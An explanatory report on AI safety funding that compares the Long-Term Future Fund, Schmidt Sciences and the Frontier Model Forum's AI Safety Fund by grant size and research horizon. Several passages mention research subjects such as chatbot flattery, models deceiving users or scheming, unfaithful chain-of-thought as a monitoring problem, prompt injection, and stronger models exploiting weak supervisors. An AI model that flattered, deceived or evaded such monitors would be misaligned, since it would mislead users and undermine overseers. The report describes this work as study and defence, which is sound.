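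The fund also tried to support work and views that other funders neglected. From August 2023 it distanced itself from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, partly to make funders' perspectives more diverse. It later became more selective about funding *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. The managers still liked this research, but Zhang and colleagues explain that other funders and employers had taken it up, and that the fund wanted to encourage work on other agendas.

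Many of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics, and the legal checks took a disproportionate amount of time. A grant to a lone theorist is a fairly simple case, though even grants to individuals could be legally complex.

### Grants to independent conceptual researchers

Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 in April 2023 for her learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study what an aligned agent would be. The grant covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with the core of her research and had found nobody else who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied instead on good references and on her contributions to other discussions, which suggested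 to him that she understood the alignment problem deeply. He guessed that her work would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works and so help other researchers choose between approaches, but said he didn't much trust his own predictions here.

Kosoy's work continues at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, one of the groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. No one yet knows whether the work will ever make an AI system safer, which is to be expected three years into a bet like this.

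The fund gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power, and another $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of work on interpretability and *shard theory*, which holds that training produces many context-dependent drives instead of a single goal. Habryka evaluated this grant too. He disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward people whose results showed he was at least partly wrong.

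He liked the experimental results best. The fund had paid a team led by Turner $115,411 for work on *steering vectors*, which change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activations. It then paid $40,000 for two collaborators to turn this research into academic papers. Both papers were available as preprints by the fund's next report, but Zhang thought that no journal or conference had published them yet. Turner's grants are some evidence that paying a theorist can produce useful experiments within a few years, but weaker evidence about whether the original theory will prove useful.

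John Wentworth, whose research on shared concepts the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports, received $180,000 for a year in September 2022 and $200,000 for another year in January 2024. Under the second grant, he planned to build products to test whether his ideas worked in practice, which is unusual for a theory project. The more distant uses he had in mind included designing AI architectures and redirecting the planning that goes on inside a trained model.

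Cole Wyeth received $50,000 in November 2023 for one year of a doctorate at the University of Waterloo, about two-thirds of it for tuition. He was studying AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and how to extend it to agents that can reason about themselves. The purpose was to understand how an AI that modifies itself might behave. Samuel Brown received $82,298 in May 2023 for twelve months of research on two related worries: that AI could permanently fix today's values in place, and that it could be too paternalistic towards people.

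In October 2023, the fund gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for theoretical work they had already done on what happens when someone optimises hard for an imperfect measure whose errors are occasionally enormous. Paying afterwards spares the funder from guessing whether a theory project will succeed. But the researcher needs another source of income in the meantime, and this becomes harder the longer the research takes.

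### Conceptual and empirical grants compared

Zhang and colleagues list 128 grants, a few of them from April 2024. The table below groups these by stated purpose. Conceptual grants are for mathematical or philosophical work on agents, goals or optimisation in general. Empirical grants are for experiments on machine-learning systems, tools for studying them, or interpretability. Mathematical work specifically about neural networks shares a separate row with projects that mix theory and experiment. Grants for training or degrees count as research only if they have a stated research topic. The last row includes governance, biosecurity, events and grants for unspecified "alignment research".

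| Kind of grant | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 7 | $0.39M |
| Theory of neural networks, or theory mixed with experiment | 7 | $0.31M |
| Empirical | 55 | $2.21M |
| Everything else | 59 | $2.04M |
| **Total** | **128** | **$4.95M** |

Empirical grants outnumbered conceptual ones by almost eight to one. Conceptual work received about 8% of the money, and more than half of that went to Wentworth. Agent foundations received a slightly smaller share, 5.5%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, but it is a narrower category than conceptual work, so the two funds may have been about equally willing to fund this kind of research.

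Several grants could go in a different row. For example, David Udell's $80,000 grant was for "technical AI alignment research", which is too broad to classify, and his previous grant was partly for conceptual work. Counting the $80,000 as conceptual would raise that total to $0.47 million.

Withheld information has a limited effect on the comparison between conceptual and empirical work. The list includes 25 grants to anonymous recipients, but it still describes their projects, so most are easy to classify. Another 13 recipients, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund not to report their grants at all. Even if all 13 were theorists, conceptual work would have received less than half as much as empirical work.

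The fund's previous list, for January 2022 to April 2023, is harder to sort because many descriptions are only a few words long. At least 18 grants were clearly conceptual, totaling about $740,000, or close to 6% of the roughly $13 million the fund recommended over that period. That total excludes Turner, whose work was partly empirical by then. The true share could be quite a bit higher, because 52 recipients, with $1.41 million between them, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. The two lists together show no clear rise or fall in the fund's appetite for theory.

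### Short stipends and slow research

Nearly all the conceptual grants lasted a year or less. Exceptions included Kosoy's two-year grant and an 18-month grant to a researcher working on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The shorter grants included three months for one researcher to work on agent foundations and six months for another to work on agent foundations and related formal work.

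A theorist on such a stipend has to apply again long before the research is finished. In September 2023 the average wait for a decision was about two months, so to avoid a gap in pay, someone with six months of funding had to apply after four months, and someone with three months had to apply after one. By then a researcher running experiments on a language model might have a promising graph, while one trying to define agency might only have a better idea of why earlier definitions failed.

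In an earlier question session with the Long-Term Future Fund, a reader complained that few independent researchers seemed to have received a second or third grant. Later records show that the fund did renew grants, including for conceptual work.

| Researcher | Earlier grant | Later grant |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Similar amount, late 2020 | $100,000 for two years, April 2023 |
| Samuel Brown | $47,074 for six months, July 2022 | $82,298 for a year, May 2023 |
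| John Wentworth | $180,000 for a year, September 2022 | $200,000 for a year, January 2024 |
| David Udell | $100,000 for a year, October 2022 | $80,000 for a year, December 2023 |

These four could more or less sustain a multi-year programme through successive grants, though possibly with gaps. The fund approved Wentworth's two grants 16 months apart, and the first covered 12 months. He may have started late or had other income, so he didn't necessarily go unpaid. The lists also don't show who was refused a renewal, or who gave up on theory without applying.

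The fund had a sensible reason to keep grants short. It often backed people with no track record, and a short grant limits the loss if someone turns out to be unsuited to research. Managers also worried about attracting people who wanted an income without much supervision, which is partly why they commonly offered new recipients about 70% of their potential earnings in industry. But someone who is coasting and someone stuck on a hard mathematical problem can look much alike after six months, especially to a manager who can't follow the mathematics. Kosoy's renewal shows that references could solve this problem for an established researcher, but newcomers would have fewer people to vouch for them.

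Some recipients moved towards work with quicker results. Two months after the fund paid Kwa for his theoretical study, it gave him $75,000 for six months of work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. Logan Smith received $40,000 in September 2022 to study how values form during training, in connection with shard theory. By October 2023 he had received another $40,000 to work on *sparse autoencoders*, a tool for finding understandable concepts inside a language model. Either may have changed direction simply because the new work looked better.

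Empirical researchers also had more places to go when a stipend ended. Zhang believes Anthropic hired some of the independent sparse autoencoder researchers the fund had supported. Thomas Larsen, the manager who evaluated another interpretability grant, advised the applicant to look for a job at an AI safety organisation, because he thought people generally got more done there than on their own. He considered the stipend a good use of money mainly if the applicant couldn't find such a job. Agent foundations has far fewer of these jobs, especially now that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute works mostly on policy. Short stipends could therefore support experimentalists until they found a job, while theorists often had to keep applying for new grants.

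### Bergal's criticisms

Bergal published her reflections on the fund in 2023, when she was preparing to step down as chair. She thought it had done a lot of good overall, and she named Kosoy among the recipients of grants she considered great. Her criticisms were mostly about how the fund treated applicants.

Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought it had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, and she took much of the blame. Part-time managers with demanding jobs struggled to keep track of deadlines, and nobody formally managed them. The open application form meant that the work never stopped, though she still thought the form had probably been a big improvement. Inexperienced managers needed more of her help, so she became a bottleneck. The managers also stopped discussing grants much, and the fund went from a lively forum to what she called a "solitary grantmaking machine", a phrase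 Zhang repeats. This matters for research that nobody can test yet, because argument between informed people is one of the few checks available.

Bergal also defended her decision to stop requiring detailed public reports on grants and to let recipients ask for privacy. Many readers disliked the change, and she accepted that outsiders learned less because of it, but she thought that making more good grants was worth it.

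The managers disagreed about how serious the delays were. In the 2023 session, a critic said the fund was failing at the basics, often missing its promised eight-week response time. Zhang called much of this very fair. Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about every comparable funder and saw little evidence that his own was slower. He agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations, but doubted this would have raised its impact by more than 10%. Another manager pointed out that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in a year or two. Zhang also attributed some of the fund's problems to Bergal's doubts about whether working on it was a better use of her time than her main job at Open Philanthropy.

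A former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise, arguing that busy experts rely on their personal networks and favour applicants they already know. Bergal put more weight on expertise. When a reader asked why the fund found it so hard to hire managers, she answered that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought excellent, or missed a reason why a grant would be bad. She couldn't always spot these errors from their summaries, so she ended up reading the whole application herself. She was confident that lowering the standard for managers would lead to worse grants, but less sure that this would outweigh the benefit of faster decisions.

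Her argument is probably strongest for conceptual research, where a newcomer has little to go on. But Habryka, an experienced manager who ran a website full of alignment theory, still had to rely on references for Kosoy, so expertise in the field didn't guarantee that he could judge a particular theory.

### Closure and the successor fund

Parikh took over from Bergal, at first as interim chair. The fund began to separate from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it, and ended up within the Centre for Effective Altruism. It had been short of money in 2023 and never returned to its earlier scale for long, if at all. The grants in the table above, plus the unreported ones, total about $5.5 million for roughly a year. The lifetime total of just under $35 million leaves less than $14 million for 2021 and the final 28 months combined, so the fund can't have averaged more than about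 $6 million a year over those 28 months.

The Long-Term Future Fund's official remit stayed broad, but in its last few years it mostly funded work on AI risk. When the managers decided to leave, they closed the fund instead of handing it over, because they thought its reputation rested on the judgement of particular people. In the fund's announcement, Parikh says he left partly because other work seemed more valuable, including Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started. He had also been limiting the grants he would consider to suit the Centre for Effective Altruism, which bore the legal and reputational risk. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it.

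About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million, to distribute to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, and gave the other $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the old fund no longer takes applications or donations.

The new fund reverses its predecessor's main staffing choice. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time and is hiring a full-time colleague. Parikh is an adviser. Donors can't yet know whether this will work better. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the charity evaluated the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but doesn't extend that conclusion to the new one.

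*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists technical AI safety and AI governance as priorities, along with supporting work such as forecasting and training. Conceptual research could qualify as technical AI safety. Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. That would cover a year for many theorists. But the fund is meant for people and organisations starting something new, so a mathematician who needs a fourth year to finish an old idea may have to look elsewhere.

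## Schmidt Sciences

A researcher who needs several years of salary has a better chance at Schmidt Sciences than at the Long-Term Future Fund. Schmidt Sciences' main AI safety programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, invites projects of up to three years and pays for doctoral students, engineers and computing. It justifies this patience by arguing that AI safety should become an academic science, with findings that stay true when companies replace their models.

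### The case for academic science

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, compares developing the most advanced AI systems to alchemy. Developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that the qualities they want will appear. The results are impressive, but developers have limited ability to predict how a model will behave in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

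Schmidt Sciences thinks current safety methods have a similar weakness. Most adjust a model after its main training, and they often improve its behaviour in familiar situations without changing what it has learned to aim for. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot flatters people and trains it on a few thousand examples of polite disagreement. The chatbot might stop flattering people in short conversations but continue in long ones. Without knowing how training produced the flattery, the company would have to start again with its next model. An explanation could help every developer that trains models in a similar way.

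Schmidt Sciences calls this kind of knowledge a global public good, which companies have too little reason to pay for, and considers academics an underused source of it.

This is mainly an argument for durable results, which don't have to take long to produce. A good method for checking whether a safety test predicts real-world behaviour might take a year to develop and stay useful for ten. In the expression used earlier, $p \times P(T > L) \times V$, the method's payoff lag $L$ is short and its durability adds to $V$. But durability is worth more to a donor with long timelines, because someone who expects powerful AI in two years gains little from a method staying useful for ten.

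### Three aims and how soon they might pay off

Schmidt Sciences attaches no dates to its research questions, so any estimate of when the answers would be usable is partly guesswork.

The agenda's first aim is to characterise and forecast *misalignment*, a mismatch between what people intend an AI system to do and what it steers towards. This includes asking why training produces one solution rather than another when many fit the data. For example, "help the user" and "win the user's approval" could score equally well in training, as long as users approve of whatever helps them. A model might learn either, and the difference would show only when a user wanted to hear something false.

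Researchers could study this by training many small models with different data or designs and comparing what each one learns with a theory's predictions. They would then have to show that the pattern holds in far larger models and turn it into a training method. That would probably take more than three years, so this question is about the closest the agenda comes to long-horizon research. Another question under the same aim is how misaligned today's systems are, and a team could produce useful findings on that within a year.

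The second aim is to develop measurements and interventions that keep working outside the settings where researchers tested them. For example, Schmidt Sciences wants to know when a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, reflects its actual reasoning closely enough to be useful for monitoring. A researcher might slip a hint into a question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. If it rarely does, overseers know not to rely on the text to reveal such influences. Developers could use that result within a year, but they might have to repeat the experiment on the next model, because different training could make its written reasoning a more or less accurate account of how it reached its answer.

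The third aim covers how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves and what risks arise when many AI systems interact. One question about oversight is when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system. Researchers can have a weak model label hard problems, train a stronger model on those labels, and compare it with a copy trained on the correct answers. This takes months because the researchers already know the correct answers. Showing that the method works is much harder when nobody knows the answers and the stronger model may be exploiting its supervisor's mistakes. Three years seems a plausible time to produce a method that a developer would use cautiously, but one that deserves much trust would probably take longer.

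Most research on this kind of oversight has been theoretical, but Schmidt Sciences thinks models are now capable enough for meaningful experiments and wants to encourage them. It considered grouping projects under this aim to speed up empirical progress.

### Terms of the awards

The 2026 call has two tiers with the same selection criteria, but the standard is higher for the larger awards. Schmidt Sciences is most interested in ambitious proposals for these, and gives priority to projects that are the lead researcher's main focus. A single $5 million award would exceed what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in an average year.

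Schmidt Sciences also has a separate pilot programme in interpretability and a fellowship programme called AI2050. The table compares their terms.

| Award | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI, tier 1 | up to $1M | 1–3 years |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, tier 2 | $1M to $5M or more | 1–3 years |
| Interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1M | 1–3 years |
| AI2050 early-career fellowship, 2024 terms | up to $300,000 | 2 years |

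The pilot is for tools that detect or reduce deception by language models, such as when a model tells a user something that conflicts with what it internally represents as true. Schmidt Sciences wants these tools to outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a second model can catch as many lies by reading the conversation, there is little reason to look inside the first one. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes evidence that ordinary training methods beat interpretability, so it seems to want a real test of interpretability.

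The pilot's awards can last three years, but it has little room for slow research. It excludes work on interpretability methods with no clear application to deception, so someone who hopes to understand neural networks in general and find uses for that understanding later would have to apply elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences says only that signs of meaningful progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment".

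Schmidt Sciences (2024) describes AI2050 as asking researchers to imagine a year 2050 in which AI has been hugely beneficial, and to pursue projects that help society get there. A project that pays off next year can qualify, even though the programme's name suggests the longest horizon of the three. The programme is also much broader than safety, with fellows working on medicine and on AI systems that do science.

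The fellowships grew from two years to three between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences named 25 fellows, who were to share up to $12 million over two years. Schmidt Futures gives the early-career terms for that year. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences named 28 fellows, eligible for more than $18 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). They receive three years of support, according to Penn Engineering's *Surbhi Goel Named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. The average total per fellow rose from at most $480,000 to about $640,000, but the average per year fell slightly, from at most $240,000 to about $215,000. Goel, a 2025 fellow and computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wants to build AI that is "reliable, predictable and safe by design". The 2026 group also has 28 fellows, six senior and 22 early-career, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

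### The awards so far

The Science of Trustworthy AI grew out of AI Safety Science, a programme Schmidt Sciences launched in February 2025. The 27 projects in its first round averaged about $370,000 each. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and OpenAI board member; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, known for his scepticism about inflated claims for AI. Daniel Kang and Bo Li of the University of Illinois were also recipients (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The Center for AI Safety provided computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models.

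At the launch, Schmidt Sciences promised support for long-term research, but it also asked for "concrete, implementable" ways to test and evaluate language models. The projects mostly fit that request. Twelve of the 27 titles mention agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Others concern benchmarks, or defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Developers could probably use much of this work within a year or two.

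*LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI* may be an exception. It is presumably Bengio's project, and he has argued for building AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. A guardrail for current models could be useful soon, but the cautious scientist AI could take many years.

The next round was about *inference-time compute*, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects, and 13 of their titles mention reasoning or chains of thought. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford University and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to make models' explanations of their reasoning more trustworthy, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. A team that includes Atlas Wang at the University of Texas is working on removing sensitive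 information from both a model's reasoning and its final answers, according to Texas ECE. If all 20 awards were the size of Aylin Caliskan's $300,000 grant, the round would have totaled $6 million.

This choice of theme shows that academic funding can follow a change in the technology fairly quickly. But it fits awkwardly with the goal of resisting obsolescence. If companies switch to models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words, research on written reasoning will lose much of its subject. (One of the 20 projects studies this "latent" kind of reasoning, so the researchers are clearly aware of the possibility.)

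The 2026 awards should be a better test, because they are the first to include the $5 million tier. Proposals were due in May and decisions in the summer. Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* lists news of the AI2050 fellows named on 1 October, but of no awards from the Trustworthy AI call or the interpretability pilot. Some winners may already know, since announcements can come late; the Tech Policy Lab announced Caliskan's 2025 award in April 2026. Until the winners are announced, outsiders can't tell whether the largest awards went to slower research or to bigger experiments.

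### Room for agent foundations

Parts of the 2026 agenda come close to agent foundations. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when "goal" is the right concept for predicting an AI system's behaviour, and when a simpler explanation, such as a rule of thumb picked up in training, works better. It also asks how internal representations of beliefs and goals emerge, and whether theoretical predictions about what models learn hold in practice. Agent foundations researchers have worked on similar questions for years, but they usually want answers that would apply to any agent, while Schmidt Sciences wants answers about neural networks.

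Schmidt Sciences' selection criteria are harder for theorists to meet. It lists vague methods ("we will explore") and failure to explain what a negative result would teach among its common reasons for rejecting a proposal. These standards are sensible for an experiment, but a theorist who is still looking for the right definition of an agent can often promise little more than to explore, and may not know what failure would look like.

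Schmidt Sciences is more explicit about what it will fund in its joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation and others on interacting AI agents, worth up to $10 million according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites formal definitions of *collective agency*, where a group of AI systems behaves like a single agent with its own goals. The definitions must be usable in realistic settings. The call excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work with no technical element or plausible path to implementation, as well as "toy systems" that don't involve frontier models.

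James Payor's result about cooperation between programs shows how this would apply in practice. The call invites proposals on a closely related subject: how agents can make credible commitments by delegating to programs whose code others can check. But a proposal from Payor would also need a convincing plan for extending his result from idealised programs to language models that use tools and remember past conversations. Without that plan, it would probably count as a toy system, though many agent foundations researchers would say that simple cases have to come first.

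Schmidt Sciences' money has to go to an American charity or its equivalent, so an independent theorist would need a host institution. It also prefers collaborations between several lead researchers and laboratories, which are easier to assemble in machine learning than in a field of one- and two-person projects. But tier 1 has no stated minimum, so a small theory grant is possible.

None of the 47 titles from the first two rounds clearly describes agent foundations research. A few sound mathematical, such as *Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games* and *Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm*, but they seem to concern particular kinds of AI system. Titles are weak evidence, but Schmidt Sciences appears to give multi-year funding for experiments on current models in the hope that they will yield general principles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually makes smaller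 grants and promises no recipient a second year of funding, but it is more willing to fund theory that has no connection to current models.

Some of Schmidt Sciences' money may reach theorists indirectly. The organization backs the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Schmidt Sciences (2025) describes planned grants of up to $1.3 million and an advisory board that includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose presence suggests some interest in mathematical work. UK AISI has since announced the first 60 grants and says total support has reached £27 million. That money comes from many governments, companies and foundations, so it is weak evidence of Schmidt Sciences' own preferences. Schmidt Sciences has also contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which mostly supports near-term work.

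### Is academic research too slow?

A critic could accept the case for a science of AI safety and still doubt that universities can produce it in time. In the 2026 call, for example, proposals were due in May and decisions in the summer. A university outside the United States may then wait up to 90 days for a check that it is equivalent to an American charity, according to Schmidt Sciences. If the professor needs a new doctoral student, that student might start in autumn 2027, since many departments admit students once a year. The student might then spend a year taking courses and learning the field, and submit a first paper in 2029. Peer review could take several more months. By then, companies would have replaced the models in the original proposal several times, and a donor with short timelines may think powerful AI could arrive before the paper is published.

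The delay does most harm to experiments on current models, because those findings can go out of date while the researchers are still hiring, whereas a theorem is still true if it arrives two years late. Most of Schmidt Sciences' projects study current models, so this objection applies more to them than to theoretical work, which the organization rarely funds.

Schmidt Sciences says it wants results that outlast the models used in the experiments. It has also tried to speed up the research. It usually gives money as a gift, which requires only a simple letter, and prefers to send the whole sum to the lead university because that tends to get money to researchers sooner. Recipients can hire postdoctoral researchers at the start of a project and get help from software engineers, access to computing and credits for using companies' models. A professor whose laboratory is already staffed could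 begin within weeks of receiving the money. Publication need not delay the results much, because AI researchers commonly post papers online before peer review.

Kolter, who holds a Schmidt Sciences grant and advises the Alignment Project, offers a different defence. In Schmidt Sciences' announcement of its role in that project, he argues that the goals of alignment may be simple to state, but researchers still have much to do to make them concrete and to build AI that meets them as capabilities improve. If he is right, a donor can't avoid the slow work by paying for quick tests. His argument supports doing the research more strongly than it supports doing it at a university, since a company or an independent laboratory could hire experienced people and start sooner.

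A doctorate often takes five years, but Schmidt Sciences' longest award lasts three, and funding for the later years depends on progress. Schmidt Sciences doesn't guarantee extensions, and it tells applicants to propose work they can finish on schedule. A professor who hires a new doctoral student for a slow, uncertain project will therefore usually need another funder before the student graduates.

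## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays for projects of a year or less, mostly on AI models that people can already use. Few funders have committed so clearly to near-term work. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn both helped finance the fund, although both can be more patient with their other grants.

### Backers and management

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for the safe development of the most capable AI models. That October they launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from themselves and four philanthropic backers: Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Forum now lists Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. The launch notice, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives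 only a combined total, so it isn't clear how much came from the companies.

Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. The fund's main purpose was to develop new tests of AI models and better methods of *red teaming*, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful abilities and behaviour.

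The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience was to support it, and Meridian (2023) also expected to draw on the technical knowledge of the Forum's member companies. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's notice about the move lists the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as one of the advantages. The Forum's board consists of officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

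### How the rules set the horizon

The fund's first round was open only to research on "deployed versions" of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A team could test a public chatbot, but not a company's unreleased model. On a strict reading, the team also couldn't train fifty small models of its own to see how goals form, an experiment that would suit Schmidt Sciences' agenda well. Agent foundations research wouldn't fit either, because it has no deployed model to study.

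The second round kept this rule for most subjects and added a limit of one year. A short grant doesn't have to mean near-term research, since the Long-Term Future Fund often paid theorists for a year or less. But in its 2024 request for proposals on cybersecurity, the AI Safety Fund also asked for practical results, a timeline with clear milestones and direct relevance to frontier models, all of which a theorist would struggle to offer.

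The Forum's definition of "frontier" shortens the horizon further. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model therefore stops qualifying once a better one has been widely deployed for a year, so a model studied for three years would probably no longer qualify by the end of the study.

The rules were looser for biosecurity. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on that subject accepted work on applications of frontier models and on related tools, such as software for designing biological molecules. It also invited technical research that included removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that users can't recover it by clever prompting or further training. The fund acknowledged that existing methods usually fail at this. A reliable method might take several years to develop,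 but applicants could propose at most one year of work.

### The grants

In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. It invited them to apply instead of holding an open competition. The recipients worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

For its second round, the fund called for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video made by AI. It offered up to $600,000 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and up to $500,000 for the others. It received more than 100 proposals and funded 11, for a total of just over $5.2 million.

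The table sorts the 11 projects by how soon after the award developers or other users could probably apply the results. The sorting is a rough judgement because the Frontier Model Forum published little more than the projects' titles.

| Likely payoff lag | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| About a year | University of Illinois | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| About a year | SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
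| About a year | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, and a study of how much AI helps people |
| About a year | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| About a year | FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safeguards and attackers |
| About a year | Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| About a year | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
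| One to three years | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents |
| One to three years | California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats |
| Possibly longer | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents |
| Possibly longer | University of Toronto | How punishment regulates groups of language models |

Seven of the 11 projects mainly produce a test, a comparison or an attack method, which someone can use as soon as it is finished. The two projects in the middle group build detectors. Apollo Research's "black box" monitors judge an agent without looking at its internal workings. A prototype might be ready within a year, but a developer would also need to know how often it misses an agent that hides its actions well. The protein detector would presumably need the companies that make DNA or proteins to adopt it.

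Proposals for these awards were due in January 2025, but the fund didn't make them until November. Meridian's closure may partly explain the delay. By then, the models applicants had in mind when writing their proposals were almost a year older. A one-year project that began with the award would finish around November 2026, so most of the second round's results may not be out yet.

### The two multi-agent projects

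The Toronto project studies *sanctioning*, or punishing those who break a rule. In a typical experiment of this kind, several language models might share a limited pool of resources. Each could take more than its share, and could also give up some of its own resources to punish another that did. Researchers would check whether the pool lasted longer when punishment was possible. The question is much older than language models, and an answer that held across many kinds of AI system could stay useful for decades.

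The Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute, is working on ways to oversee networks of AI agents as they grow. A person can't read all the messages among ten thousand agents, so other AI systems would probably have to do much of the checking. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on agents asked for ways that AI systems could do this reliably. As with the oversight research on Schmidt Sciences' agenda, a method that deserves much trust could take far longer to develop than a demonstration.

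Both projects come from a call that covered only deployed frontier models and limited projects to one year and $500,000. They are probably first steps on long-horizon questions, and the fund has not promised to pay for follow-up work. However, it has funded some organisations more than once, including SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which won second-round grants after finishing earlier projects for the fund.

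### A virology test and a laboratory trial

SecureBio's earlier project was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Many include photographs or microscope images. The test measures whether an AI model can give the kind of advice an experienced virologist might give a colleague whose experiment has failed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it.

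The test is hard even for specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses it to assess a new AI model, reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images. A model that beats this score can answer questions that many virologists can't. But the test can't measure how well a model would help a beginner do the work.

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, also paid for a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The Forum announced the trial separately from the AI Safety Fund's grants, so the money may not have come from the fund. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the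 latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

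The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Still, the results suggest that a model's high score on the virology test can overstate how much it would help a beginner.

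The trial is an example of near-term research that went well. It began in June 2025, and its results came out about eight months later, in February 2026. The results also became outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

### The remaining money

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The fund totals $12 million, according to the Forum's annual report. After the two rounds, at most $2.8 million is left, and administrative costs would reduce this. At the second round's average of about $475,000 a grant, that would pay for five or six more projects.

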